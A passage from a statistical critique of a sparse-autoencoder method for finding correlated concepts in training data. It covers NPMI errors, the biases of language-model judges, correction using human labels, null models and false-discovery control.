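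The calculation probably divided counts from 1,000 documents by 5,000. If the judge labelled all 5,000, only about 16% of the internet comments expressed a personal opinion or anecdote and only 15% used informal language, which is hard to believe. If the counts came from 1,000 documents, the published scores are too high, and the table below shows how much they change.

| Pair proposed by the language model | Documents with each property | Shared | Published NPMI | NPMI with a total of 1,000 |
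|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical study / specialised medical terminology (Pile) | 199 / 236 | 195 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Informal language / personal opinion or anecdote | about 740 / 790 | about 640 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Religious references / critique of institutional religion | 72 / 27 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Discussion of gun control / arguments about gun ownership | 11 / 10 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Critique of political correctness / defence of free speech | 11 / 9 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
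| Profanity / strong disapproval or contempt | 59 / about 690 | 53 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Correcting for chance overlap weakens the correlations between common properties the most. Informal language and personal opinion each appear in about three quarters of the comments, so they share many comments by chance. The link between profanity and contempt also nearly disappears. It had looked like a strong rule in one direction because 90% of profane comments were contemptuous, but about 69% of all comments were contemptuous.

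It is unclear whether the scores for the SAE pairs and the random pairs were calculated with the same total. If so, those scores are also too high. If not, the SAE search beat the language model by more than the plot suggests. The topic model used no judge and had all 5,000 documents, so its total was probably right. An auditor should ask for the four counts behind any score: the number of documents with each property, the number with both, and the total.

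The counts also show that some scores are based on very little text. The score for political correctness and free speech, 0.59 before correction and 0.48 after, comes from only two comments, so it is weak evidence of a link.

### High scores for obvious pairs

Verified NPMI measures whether two properties are correlated, but a high score doesn't mean the correlation is worth knowing about. The pair "medical research study or clinical trial" and "use of specialized medical terminology" had one of the highest scores on the Pile, but an auditor learns nothing from it because medical studies almost always use medical terminology. Similarly, legal documents correlated with formal legal language (0.88), and texts about food correlated with mentions of ingredients or cooking methods (0.81). The language model proposed these features even though it had been told to avoid ones that were "trivially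 similar or extremely related".

Most of the language model's proposals on the Pile had published scores above 0.6, while most of those on CivilComments scored lower. The Pile mixes very different kinds of documents, so descriptions of one kind, such as code and error messages, easily produce high scores. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the model understood the Pile better. Internet comments are more alike, and the model's proposals for them were often about tone, such as sarcasm in comments about politicians.

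If researchers judged methods only by verified NPMI, a method that listed near-synonyms would score best. The SAE search uses a similarity filter to guard against this, and comparing methods makes sense only if their lists are equally free of obvious pairs. To test this, researchers could mix pairs from all the methods, hide which method produced each one, and ask people to guess how often the two properties occur together. A pair would count as informative if the true figure was far from the guesses.

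Researchers can also test whether a finding is useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes such a test of single features, rather than pairs, from agents trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy. The test included automated evaluation and two studies with human users. Adding the discovered features to an untrained agent's system prompt also improved its performance by 14.2%. Researchers could test a correlation in training data in a similar way, for example by checking whether knowing about it helps an auditor predict a model's behaviour.

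At the other end of the scale, the language model proposed that critiques of media bias go with discussion of Russian interference in elections. The published score for this plausible-sounding pair was 0. Both conditional probabilities were also 0, so no judged comment contained both topics. In that case the score should be -1 if each topic occurred separately, and it is undefined if one never occurred. The published 0 is therefore probably a placeholder and doesn't show that the topics are independent.

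The language model may not have invented the link, either. Its prompt allowed correlations found in only a few documents, and if it had seen three such comments among the 5,000, the judge's sample could easily have contained none of them. A low verified score is therefore weak evidence against a rare pair.

### Offensive comments about religion, race and gender

The correlations most relevant to an audit came from CivilComments, where latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for religion, race and gender. The search also linked Donald Trump with policies, which suggests only that many comments discuss the two together. On the Pile, it linked question-and-answer formats with software, and biographies with category labels.

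Auditors are usually interested in concepts broader than single latents, so for CivilComments, Jiang and colleagues added a step in which they grouped the pairs into hypotheses by hand and had the judge check the comments for eight broad topics: offensive content, religion, atheism, women, black people, white people, Trump and policies. The judge confirmed most of the hypothesised correlations. According to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, the language-model baseline's output had included only the link between offensiveness and religion.

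A confirmed link doesn't show whether most offensive comments mention religion, or whether most comments that mention religion are offensive. The post therefore recommends checking the conditional probability in each direction.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 150 are offensive, 100 mention religion and 30 do both. Then 30% of the comments that mention religion are offensive, compared with 15% of all comments. In the other direction, 20% of the offensive comments mention religion, compared with 10% of all comments. Neither "most" claim is true. But mentioning religion doubles the chance that a comment is offensive, and being offensive doubles the chance that it mentions religion. The two ratios are always equal:

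$$\frac{P(\text{offensive} \mid \text{religion})}{P(\text{offensive})} = \frac{P(\text{religion} \mid \text{offensive})}{P(\text{religion})}$$

The 30% is probably the more important figure for someone worried about what a model might learn, because it describes how often religion appears alongside offensive text in the training data. A moderator deciding which offensive comments to read first would care more about the 20%. NPMI for this example is only 0.20, even though the rate of offensive comments doubles, so an auditor who dismissed every correlation with a verified NPMI below 0.6 would miss it.

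The judge's definitions limit what these findings show. A comment counted under "women" if it mentioned women, a female subject or the concept of the female gender, and under "offensive" if it was offensive, questionable, toxic, inappropriate or otherwise objectionable. The offence did not have to be aimed at women, so a rude defence of women's rights would count under both labels, just as an insult to women would. The evidence therefore supports a correlation between offensive comments and mentions of these groups, but showing that the comments are biased against them would also require checking whom the comments target.

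### Toxicity labels as an answer key

CivilComments came with toxicity labels, which provide a check that most natural data lacks. Nobody planted the toxic comments for this test, and neither the SAE nor the language-model judge helped produce the labels. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes using the original toxicity label alongside the judge to establish which concepts were present.

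This is useful because the two sources are unlikely to have the same errors. If the latents for offensive language fire on any mention of religion, and the judge also wrongly labels such comments offensive, both will show the same false correlation. The toxicity labels may have faults too, but they didn't come from the same language models. A correlation that appears with both the labels and the judge is therefore more convincing than one that appears only with the judge.

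The labels also cover all 5,000 comments without extra work, so there is no need to shrink the sample to 1,000. An auditor can also use them to count how many of the toxic comments the "offensive" latents missed. This gives a miss rate for that one concept, a measurement that is usually impossible on natural text.

They could also support a different search. An auditor could compare the toxicity column with each of the 61,521 labelled latents, instead of comparing 1.9 billion pairs of latents, and rank the latents by how strongly they correlate with toxicity. If latents for religion, race and gender ranked near the top, the finding would no longer depend on latents for offensive language.

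However, the key covers only half of each pair. Checking whether toxic comments tend to mention religion also requires labels for which comments mention religion, and here the judge supplied them. Toxicity also differs slightly from what the latents and the judge detect. Goodfire's label for hundreds of the latents is "Offensive request from the user", which describes chats with an assistant, and the judge's definition includes "questionable" comments that may not be toxic. The key, the latents and the judge would probably disagree on some comments even if each were right by its own standard.

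The search found which subjects offensive language goes with in CivilComments, without using the toxicity labels. This is more interesting than finding offensive language there, which was expected because the dataset was assembled to study toxicity.

### A weaker link in chatbot responses

The 2025 post also describes a search on 5,000 model responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different chatbots. The search used a stricter cut-off for NPMI (0.8) and a looser cut-off for label similarity (0.3). Several pairs linked latents for narrative text with latents for offensive content. The researchers suspected that much of the offensive content took the form of stories, probably because people use fictional prompts to get it.

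When a judge labelled which responses were "offensive" and which were "narrative", the two labels co-occurred, though the post describes the link as not extremely strong. The search still found a correlation that the language-model baseline hadn't proposed. But the pairs that led to it had passed a very demanding cut-off of 0.8, so it is surprising that the correlation in the text was much weaker.

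*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* offers part of the explanation by noting that the latents labelled as offensive often fired on responses that were not offensive, and that people disagree about what counts as offensive. If such a latent actually responds to tense or violent scenes, it will fire in many stories. Its high NPMI with narrative latents would then reflect a real correlation between such scenes and narrative, but would be misleading as evidence about offensive content.

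The hypothesis was also broader than the pairs behind it. One latent might fire only on one kind of villain's speech and another only on one kind of scene-setting, and these could go together almost perfectly even if offensive content in general didn't go with narrative in general. The Chatbot Arena result shows why the judge needs to check the final hypothesis as well as the pairs that suggested it.

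### Why the check can't count missed correlations

An auditor can estimate precision, the share of returned pairs that are true, by checking a random sample of them against the documents. The auditor has to choose the NPMI cut-off above which a pair counts as true, which is one reason to plot the whole distribution of verified NPMI, as Jiang and colleagues did. With a cut-off and an accurate judge, a few hundred pairs are enough for a reasonable estimate.

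The same approach doesn't work for recall, the share of true correlations that the search returned, because the missed ones could be anywhere among the pairs left out. Checking random pairs hardly helps. Suppose an auditor checked 100 random pairs and found none correlated. At 95% confidence, the share of correlated pairs could still be as high as 3%, or about 57 million out of 1.9 billion.

Checking pairs just below the cut-off would be more productive. If an auditor judged 200 pairs with an NPMI between 0.5 and 0.6 and found that 60 were true correlations, about 30% of the pairs in that range would be misses. If the range contained 50,000 pairs, around 15,000 would be misses, including duplicates. The auditor could do the same for pairs that the similarity filter removed, where stereotypes are most likely to be.

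None of this covers concepts that have no latent in the dictionary. A language model reading the documents is not restricted to the dictionary, so its proposals can reveal some of these concepts. Any proposal that passes the judge but is absent from the SAE's list is a known miss, and counting these misses would give a lower bound on how much the search overlooks.

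## Can a language-model judge serve as the answer key?

Verified NPMI depends entirely on a judge's yes/no answers, so errors in those answers affect it. Unrelated mistakes about two concepts usually make the concepts look less correlated than they are, but mistakes about both concepts in the same texts can make them look correlated when they aren't.

### How errors weaken or create a correlation

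Suppose two concepts always occur together, in 10% of texts, so their true NPMI is 1. The judge misses each concept in 30% of the texts that contain it, and the misses are independent. It then marks each concept in 7% of texts and both in 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%, so

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log(0.049 / 0.07^2)}{-\log 0.049} \approx 0.76$$

If the judge missed both concepts in the same 30% of those texts, it would be just as accurate on each concept, but NPMI would stay at 1.

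Now suppose two concepts are unrelated and each occurs in 10% of texts, so their true NPMI is 0. The judge wrongly marks both on a random 5% of texts and makes no other errors. It marks each concept in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5% of texts and both in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, so

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log(0.0595 / 0.145^2)}{-\log 0.0595} \approx 0.37$$

The problem is worse for rare concepts. If two unrelated concepts each occur in 1% of texts and the judge wrongly marks both as present in a random 1%, their NPMI is 0.70, which passes the search's cut-off of 0.6 even though the judge is right about each concept in 99% of texts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues more generally that a model with 95% accuracy can bias statistical estimates by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study.

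### Why the errors might coincide

The prompt that Jiang and colleagues gave their judge could produce shared false alarms, partly because it instructed the judge to accept text merely "related to the feature's concept". A lenient judge could mark a comment about funding for abortion clinics as related to both religion and women, even if it mentioned neither. Any topic that borders on two concepts can link them in this way. To compare datasets, the researchers used a much stricter prompt, with instructions to assess one property at a time, give a few sentences of reasoning and answer "NO" if unsure.

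The judge also answered for a whole list of labels in one call, so each answer became part of the text it used to produce the next. After marking a comment as offensive, it may be more likely to mark it as hostile to religion.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found signs of this when GPT-4 rated news summaries for four qualities in a single output. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. This comparison doesn't include GPT-4 rating each quality separately, so some of the gap may have had another cause. The order of rating also mattered for GPT-3.5, whose coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when it rated coherence first, and less well after it had rated two or three other qualities.

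Those models are now old, and newer evidence is less alarming. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes an audit of 12 judges for the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a text influences the ratings of its separate qualities. In a comparison on two sets of essays, using the same measure for judges and people, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. People can also make correlated errors, so a sample rated by people needs some of the same precautions as a judge.

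Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, defend asking several questions in one prompt. They tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that experts had coded. With up to ten questions per prompt, seven of the models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their accuracy when asked one question at a time. With 25 questions, those seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. However, they measured accuracy on each question separately, and the example with rare concepts shows that a judge with 99% accuracy can still produce a large false correlation. A test for false correlations would have to measure whether errors on different questions fall on the same tweets.

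### How often do model labels lead to wrong conclusions?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers would reach a different conclusion if they replaced human labels with a model's. ("Hacking" here means choosing a model and prompt that lead to false results, intentionally or not.) They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. They used the human labels, and then each model's labels, to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a model as wrong if its labels reversed the direction of a difference or changed whether it was statistically significant.

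The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. It weights equally the hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. GPT-4o, the best model, found a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed. Labels assigned at random missed 93% of the differences but produced a false one in only 8% of cases. As in the worked examples, random errors mostly hide relationships, and only systematic errors create many false ones.

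On one task, a model with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, although the gains from using larger models were already shrinking.

The risk for verified NPMI could be lower than these figures because Baumann and colleagues tested for statistical significance. A few changed labels can flip a result close to the threshold, whereas a high NPMI may stay high. The risk could also be higher, because their models labelled only one of the two variables in each hypothesis. The other, such as the party or the presence of a keyword, was known. In verified NPMI the judge labels both variables, so its errors on the two can coincide, which couldn't happen in this study.

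With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with at least 30% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical correction lowered the false-positive rate to about the same level as human labels alone, or lower. But it also raised the share of true differences that researchers missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Researchers find more true differences without correction partly because they are treating thousands of unreliable labels as reliable, which makes almost any difference look significant.

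### Correcting the judge with a human sample

An auditor can keep the judge and use a human sample to estimate its bias. The simplest method is prediction-powered inference. To estimate the share of documents that contain both concepts, it works as follows:

1. The judge labels every document, and the auditor calculates the share it marks with both concepts.
2. People label a random sample of the documents without seeing the judge's answers.
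3. Within that sample, the auditor subtracts the human share from the judge's share. The difference is an estimate of the judge's bias.
4. The auditor subtracts this bias from the share in step 1.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator in this form:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the judge's share over all documents, $m$ is the size of the human sample, and $\hat{Y}_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the human label for document $j$. The auditor corrects the share for each concept alone in the same way, then puts the three corrected shares into the NPMI formula.

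Suppose the judge that produced an NPMI of 0.37 for two uncorrelated concepts has labelled 5,000 documents, and people label 400 of them. In this sample, the judge marks both concepts in 24 documents and people do in 4, so the estimated bias is 5 percentage points. The judge marks both concepts in 5.95% of all 5,000 documents, so the corrected share is 5.95% − 5% = 0.95%. For each concept separately, the judge marks 58 documents in the sample and people mark 40, which gives a corrected share of 10%. With these corrected shares, NPMI is -0.01, so the false correlation is gone.

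The corrected estimate is still very uncertain. The 95% interval for the share with both concepts runs from 0 to about 3.2%, and at the upper end NPMI would be 0.34. The 400 human labels alone would have given a narrower interval, from about 0 to 2%, because correcting such a poor judge adds more noise than its extra labels remove. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least about 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For documents with both concepts, this judge's squared correlation is 0.16.

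Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), is more flexible. The auditor decides in advance how likely each document is to go to a human labeller. The probabilities can differ, provided that they are known and none is zero. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the judge's label and other information, and each document gets an adjusted value:

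$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

In this formula, $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $y_i$ is the human label, $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting the document, and $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled it and 0 otherwise. An unlabelled document keeps its prediction. If a labelled document had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, its prediction error counts ten times, to represent the similar documents that nobody labelled. The analysis then uses the adjusted values. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), both this method and prediction-powered inference remain valid without assumptions about the judge's errors.

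Unequal sampling probabilities are very useful for rare pairs. If two concepts appear together in 1% of documents, a random sample of 100 will contain about one such document. In the example, an auditor could instead have people check 200 of the roughly 300 documents that the judge marked with both concepts, and 200 of the other 4,700. If the judge never misses a document with both, the standard error of the corrected share falls from about 1.1 percentage points to about 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise recommends dividing the human-checked sample between the judge's answers to get narrower confidence intervals.

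The evidence on whether correction beats human labels alone is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors on average. In a maths reasoning test described in *LUCID* (2026), design-based supervised learning with 200 expert labels produced estimates with less than a seventh of the error from using the same labels alone, but the advantage disappeared by about 1,200 labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that on one misinformation dataset, the method did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. An auditor should probably calculate both estimates and prefer the one with the narrower interval.

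### Are the labels reliable?

A judge can only check the label it receives, so if that label misdescribes the latent, even a perfect judge will measure the wrong concept.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well latents match their labels on three sets of 1,000 documents: texts from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's chat responses. They sampled 100 latents that fired in more than 10% of the documents and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which documents fitted each label. They scored the latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of documents a latent fired on that the judge matched to its label) and recall (the share of documents the judge matched to the label that the latent fired on). When they wrote new labels for each dataset, latents from the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a higher median F1 than those from an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the chat responses, but about the same on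 the other two datasets. With Goodfire's original labels, the larger model's scores were similar on all three. They concluded that raising F1 would probably require better SAEs rather than larger reader models.

This test treats the judge as the truth, so it measures agreement between latent and judge. If both respond to the word "black" when the label is about race, F1 goes up. Testing common latents also makes the results look better. A latent that fires at random in 60% of documents gets an F1 of 0.6 on a concept present in 60% of them. If both rates are 2%, the F1 is 0.02. Many of the search's most striking pairs involve rarer latents, which the test left out.

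A label may also depend on which examples the labelling model saw. To study the scores that researchers use to rate labels, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents from each of two language models under varying conditions. The table shows how much of the variation in two of the scores came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that each latent got the same score every time the process was repeated, and a value near 0 means that almost none of the variation came from stable differences. In "detection", a model uses the label to pick out texts on which the latent fires. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked words fit the label.

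| What the researchers changed | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | Fuzzing, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested, but even its scores for individual latents changed a great deal when new examples were drawn. The average over all latents barely moved, so looking only at averages hides the problem. Part of the disagreement between scores from different text collections is legitimate, since a latent can have a clearer meaning in one kind of text than in another, but that doesn't explain the changes between random draws from the same collection.

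These models were smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the texts were only 32 tokens long, so the values may not carry over. But Jiang and colleagues also base each label on a single draw of examples. An auditor could label the latents in the most important pairs three or four times, using a different draw each time, and distrust any pair whose verified NPMI changes from draw to draw.

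### What a sound protocol would contain

The judge should never see both labels of a pair in the same call. The safest option is a separate call for each label on each document, but 400 labels and 1,000 documents would take 400,000 calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that separate calls increase the number of requests far more than the cost. A cheaper option is to include ten labels in each call, which reduced accuracy only slightly for Pipal and colleagues, and to put the two labels of a pair in different calls. Each call should also start with a fresh context, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a judge's earlier score can remain in the context of a later call.

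The judge should not be shown which labels form a pair or where the latents fired. The instruction should require the property itself, not something related to it, and the auditor should settle the wording before seeing any results. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed, just by choosing among models and prompts.

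A second judge adds less than a full independent vote because language models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges would be worth about 1.4. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap between ordinary language models and a model that returns only probabilities. When that model was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

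Having one judge label the first concept in a pair and the other judge label the second would be more useful. A shared false alarm then requires both models to make a mistake on the same text. If both judges label both concepts, the auditor can calculate NPMI within each judge's labels and across the two sets. A much lower score across judges suggests that some of the correlation came from one judge's biases.

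This can't reveal errors that both judges make, so the protocol also needs a human sample. People should label documents without seeing the judges' answers, and ideally different people should label the two concepts, to avoid the halo effect. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate a correction, and rare pairs will need far more. Human labels are expensive, so they are best reserved for the few pairs that an auditor intends to report or act on.

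## Could the correlation be chance or a product of the search?

Even if a judge makes no mistakes, a correlation in 5,000 documents could be due to chance in which documents the auditor sampled. A search over 1.9 billion pairs will return many such chance correlations unless its rules exclude them. Whether the rules exclude them depends mainly on how rare the latents are.

### Rare latents

Suppose two unrelated latents each fire in 5 of 5,000 documents. If they share one document, their overlap is 200 times what independence predicts, and their NPMI is about 0.62, which is above the cut-off of 0.6. Only about 0.5% of such pairs share a document by chance, but 10,000 latents of this kind form about 50 million pairs, so about 250,000 pairs would pass by chance.

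The problem shrinks quickly as latents become more common. The table gives the exact chances for unrelated latents in 5,000 documents.

| Documents in which each latent fires | Shared documents expected | Needed for NPMI above 0.6 | Chance for one unrelated pair | False finds among 10,000 such latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3 | 7 in 10 million | 34 |
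| 20 | 0.08 | 6 | 7 in 100 billion | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 16 | below 1 in 10²⁰ | practically 0 |

Requiring each latent to fire in at least 50 documents nearly eliminates the problem, because a pair at that minimum needs 16 shared documents, and chance alone would produce an average of 0.5. The minimum is 1% of the sample, the same share that Jiang and colleagues required when they searched for growing habits in OpenAI's models. More common latents are also safe, since two that each fire in 1,000 documents need 669 shared documents, more than 40 standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance.

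A floor can also remove real correlations. Some of the planted ones were present in only ten texts, and a floor of 50 would have removed any latent that fired only in those texts. An exact probability is a better filter. If two unrelated latents each fire in ten of 1,000 documents, the chance that they fire in the same ten is about 4 in 10²⁴. If each fires in only one document, the chance that they fire in the same one is 1 in 1,000. NPMI gives a perfect match its maximum score of 1 in both cases.

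Selecting pairs by rank does not protect against chance, because any table has a top 1%, even one filled at random. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that keeps the top 1% of latent pairs by normalised mutual information, a score related to NPMI. Chance matters less for that method because its purpose is to sort latents into clusters, but an auditor who always reads the top 100 pairs needs to know how high the top 100 would score in data without correlations.

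### What should the null model keep?

Almost any pair above a sensible floor easily passes a test against independence, so an auditor learns little from that test. A null model that reproduces the uninteresting properties of the data is a more useful comparison. *ALICE and the Caterpillar* (Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato, 2025) defines a null model as a set of datasets that share chosen properties with the real one, together with a probability for each dataset. The chosen properties represent what the researcher already knows or assumes, and the test checks whether they are enough to explain the result.

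The simplest version is a permutation test on one pair. The auditor shuffles the ones and zeros in one latent's column, counts the shared documents again, and repeats this $T$ times. Each shuffle keeps both latents' frequencies but breaks any link between them. The p-value, which is the chance of an overlap at least this large under the null model, is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with at least the observed overlap}}{1 + T}$$

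The added ones prevent a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

For a single pair, the auditor can skip the shuffling and calculate the probability exactly, as in the table above. Textbook approximations are risky here. A chi-square test, the usual test for a link between two yes/no properties, would put the two latents that share one document in five about 14 standard deviations from independence, although an overlap like that has a 1 in 200 probability of arising by chance.

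Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, in *Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization*, point out another weakness of such tests, which is that they depend only on the properties being compared and ignore the rest of the dataset. In a table of latents, some documents have far more ones than others, often because they are longer. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 documents are long, and two unrelated latents each fire in 20% of the long documents and 1% of the short ones. Each fires in 240 documents, so independence predicts about 12 shared documents, but on average they share 40. A permutation test would call this overwhelming evidence of a link, even though the latents have nothing to do with each other once length is known. (NPMI is only 0.26, so this pair would fail the search's cut-off.)

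Swap randomisation deals with this by keeping the row totals as well as the column totals. It works as follows:

1. Pick two documents and two latents such that the first document has only the first latent and the second document has only the second.
2. Exchange the entries, so that each document now has the other latent.
3. Repeat until the table is thoroughly mixed, then count the overlaps.

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

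Each swap preserves the number of documents in which each latent fires and the number of latents that fire in each document. The shuffled tables therefore show how much overlap between latents those totals produce on their own.

It is hard to know when the table is thoroughly mixed. *Summarizing Data Succinctly with the Most Informative Itemsets* (2019) notes that no theory gives the required number of swaps, so researchers use rules of thumb such as one swap for every 1 in the table. If 5,000 documents had 1,000 active latents each, that rule would require five million swaps per shuffled table.

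*Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) offers a cheaper alternative that keeps the totals only on average. Each cell of the table gets its own probability, $p_{di}$, that latent $i$ fires in document $d$, based on the totals for that document and latent. The expected overlap of two latents is then a sum over documents:

$$E[C_{ij}] = \sum_d p_{di}\,p_{dj}$$

In the example with long and short documents, this gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 4,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 40.4, which matches the actual overlap between the unrelated latents, so the apparent link disappears without any shuffling.

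The choice of null model affects which patterns are significant. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) reports fewer significant patterns when the null model kept row totals than when it kept only column totals. Applied to latents, Preti and colleagues' null model also preserves how often latents of a given frequency fire in documents with a given number of active latents. If rare latents fire mostly in documents where many others fire, they still do so after shuffling. The patterns that were significant under this model differed from those under earlier models.

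Preti and colleagues generally prefer null models that keep more properties, but an auditor can't keep them all. A null model that kept the overlap of every pair would reproduce every correlation exactly, so no pair could be surprising. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (2020) describes adding patterns to the null model once they are known, such as clusters of similar rows, and then testing what remains. An auditor could do the same with the correlations already on the list, to find out which others merely follow from them.

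### Testing 1.9 billion pairs

A p-value below 0.05 is meaningless for a pair chosen from 1.9 billion, because about 95 million unrelated pairs would reach it by chance. The problem is severe even with far fewer tests. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example in which an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Testing each concept at the 5% level would find the 100 real effects and 495 false ones, so 83% of the discoveries would be false.

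The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 1.9 billion pairs, this requires a p-value below about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Two latents that each fire in ten of 5,000 documents would have to fire together in five, instead of the three that NPMI requires. The correction keeps the chance of any false find below 5%, which is stricter than an exploratory search needs.

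The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false finds in the list. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

and reports the first $r$ pairs. Here $q$ is the acceptable share of false finds, for example 5%. Suppose 20,000 pairs have p-values below 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. If all 1.9 billion pairs were unrelated, about 1,000 would have p-values that small, which is 5% of 20,000. The whole list therefore qualifies. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends this kind of control for screening and the stricter kind for confirming particular claims.

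An auditor should filter pairs by label similarity before applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because the filter removes mostly true correlations. Pairs such as dogs and pets are truly correlated and have similar labels, while accidental pairs usually have unrelated labels and so pass the filter. Suppose the auditor applies the procedure first and gets a list of 100,000 pairs, 5% of them false. If the filter then removes 95% of the true pairs but only half of the false ones, 4,750 true pairs and 2,500 false ones remain, so over a third of the list is false. Filtering first is valid as long as the labels don't depend on the documents being searched.

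Shuffling can't easily supply p-values this small. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a framework for drawing biological hypotheses from genetic sequences, uses 100,000 permutations, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. With 1.9 billion pairs, 380,000 would have to reach that minimum before the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could accept any. *SeqMaestro* also reports a simpler figure that needs far fewer shuffles, the number of finds in a shuffled run divided by the number in the real run. If the search returned 20,000 pairs from the real table and an average of 400 from shuffled tables, the null model would account for about 2% of the finds. The auditor can run every filter on the shuffled tables too, so that the figure describes the list a person will read.

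The tests also overlap, because each latent belongs to more than 61,000 pairs. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence, but nobody has shown that pairs of latents meet either condition. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence, but for 1.9 billion pairs its threshold is about 22 times stricter. In *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), only 254 of 2,707 findings survived such a correction, partly because the p-values came from a test that could not go below 2/256. The correction would matter little for strong pairs of latents with exact p-values, since a pair that shares 16 of 50 documents easily passes either version.

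Duplicate latents cause a different problem. If hundreds of latents for offensive requests fire in the same documents, and those documents happen to mention gardening, the search returns hundreds of false pairs. Most samples wouldn't contain this coincidence, so the false discovery rate, which is an average over samples, can be low even though an unlucky sample produces a list that is mostly wrong. Carlson therefore also considers limiting the probability that the share of false pairs exceeds a chosen level, such as 10%.

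### Why the strongest pairs look too strong

A real correlation can still make the list by luck. Suppose many pairs of latents each fire in 50 documents, and their true overlap is 20%. On average, such a pair shares 10 documents, which gives an NPMI of 0.48. But the count varies between samples, and about 3% of the time it is 16 or more, which is enough to pass the cut-off of 0.6. If there were 100,000 such pairs, about 3,000 would make the list, all with an apparent overlap of at least 32%. In a new sample, their average overlap would fall back to 20%.

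Correlations selected because they were the largest in a search tend to be overestimated. This effect, often called the winner's curse, is worst when weak correlations greatly outnumber strong ones, as they probably do here. It also affects pairs that are truly correlated, so controlling the false discovery rate doesn't remove it.

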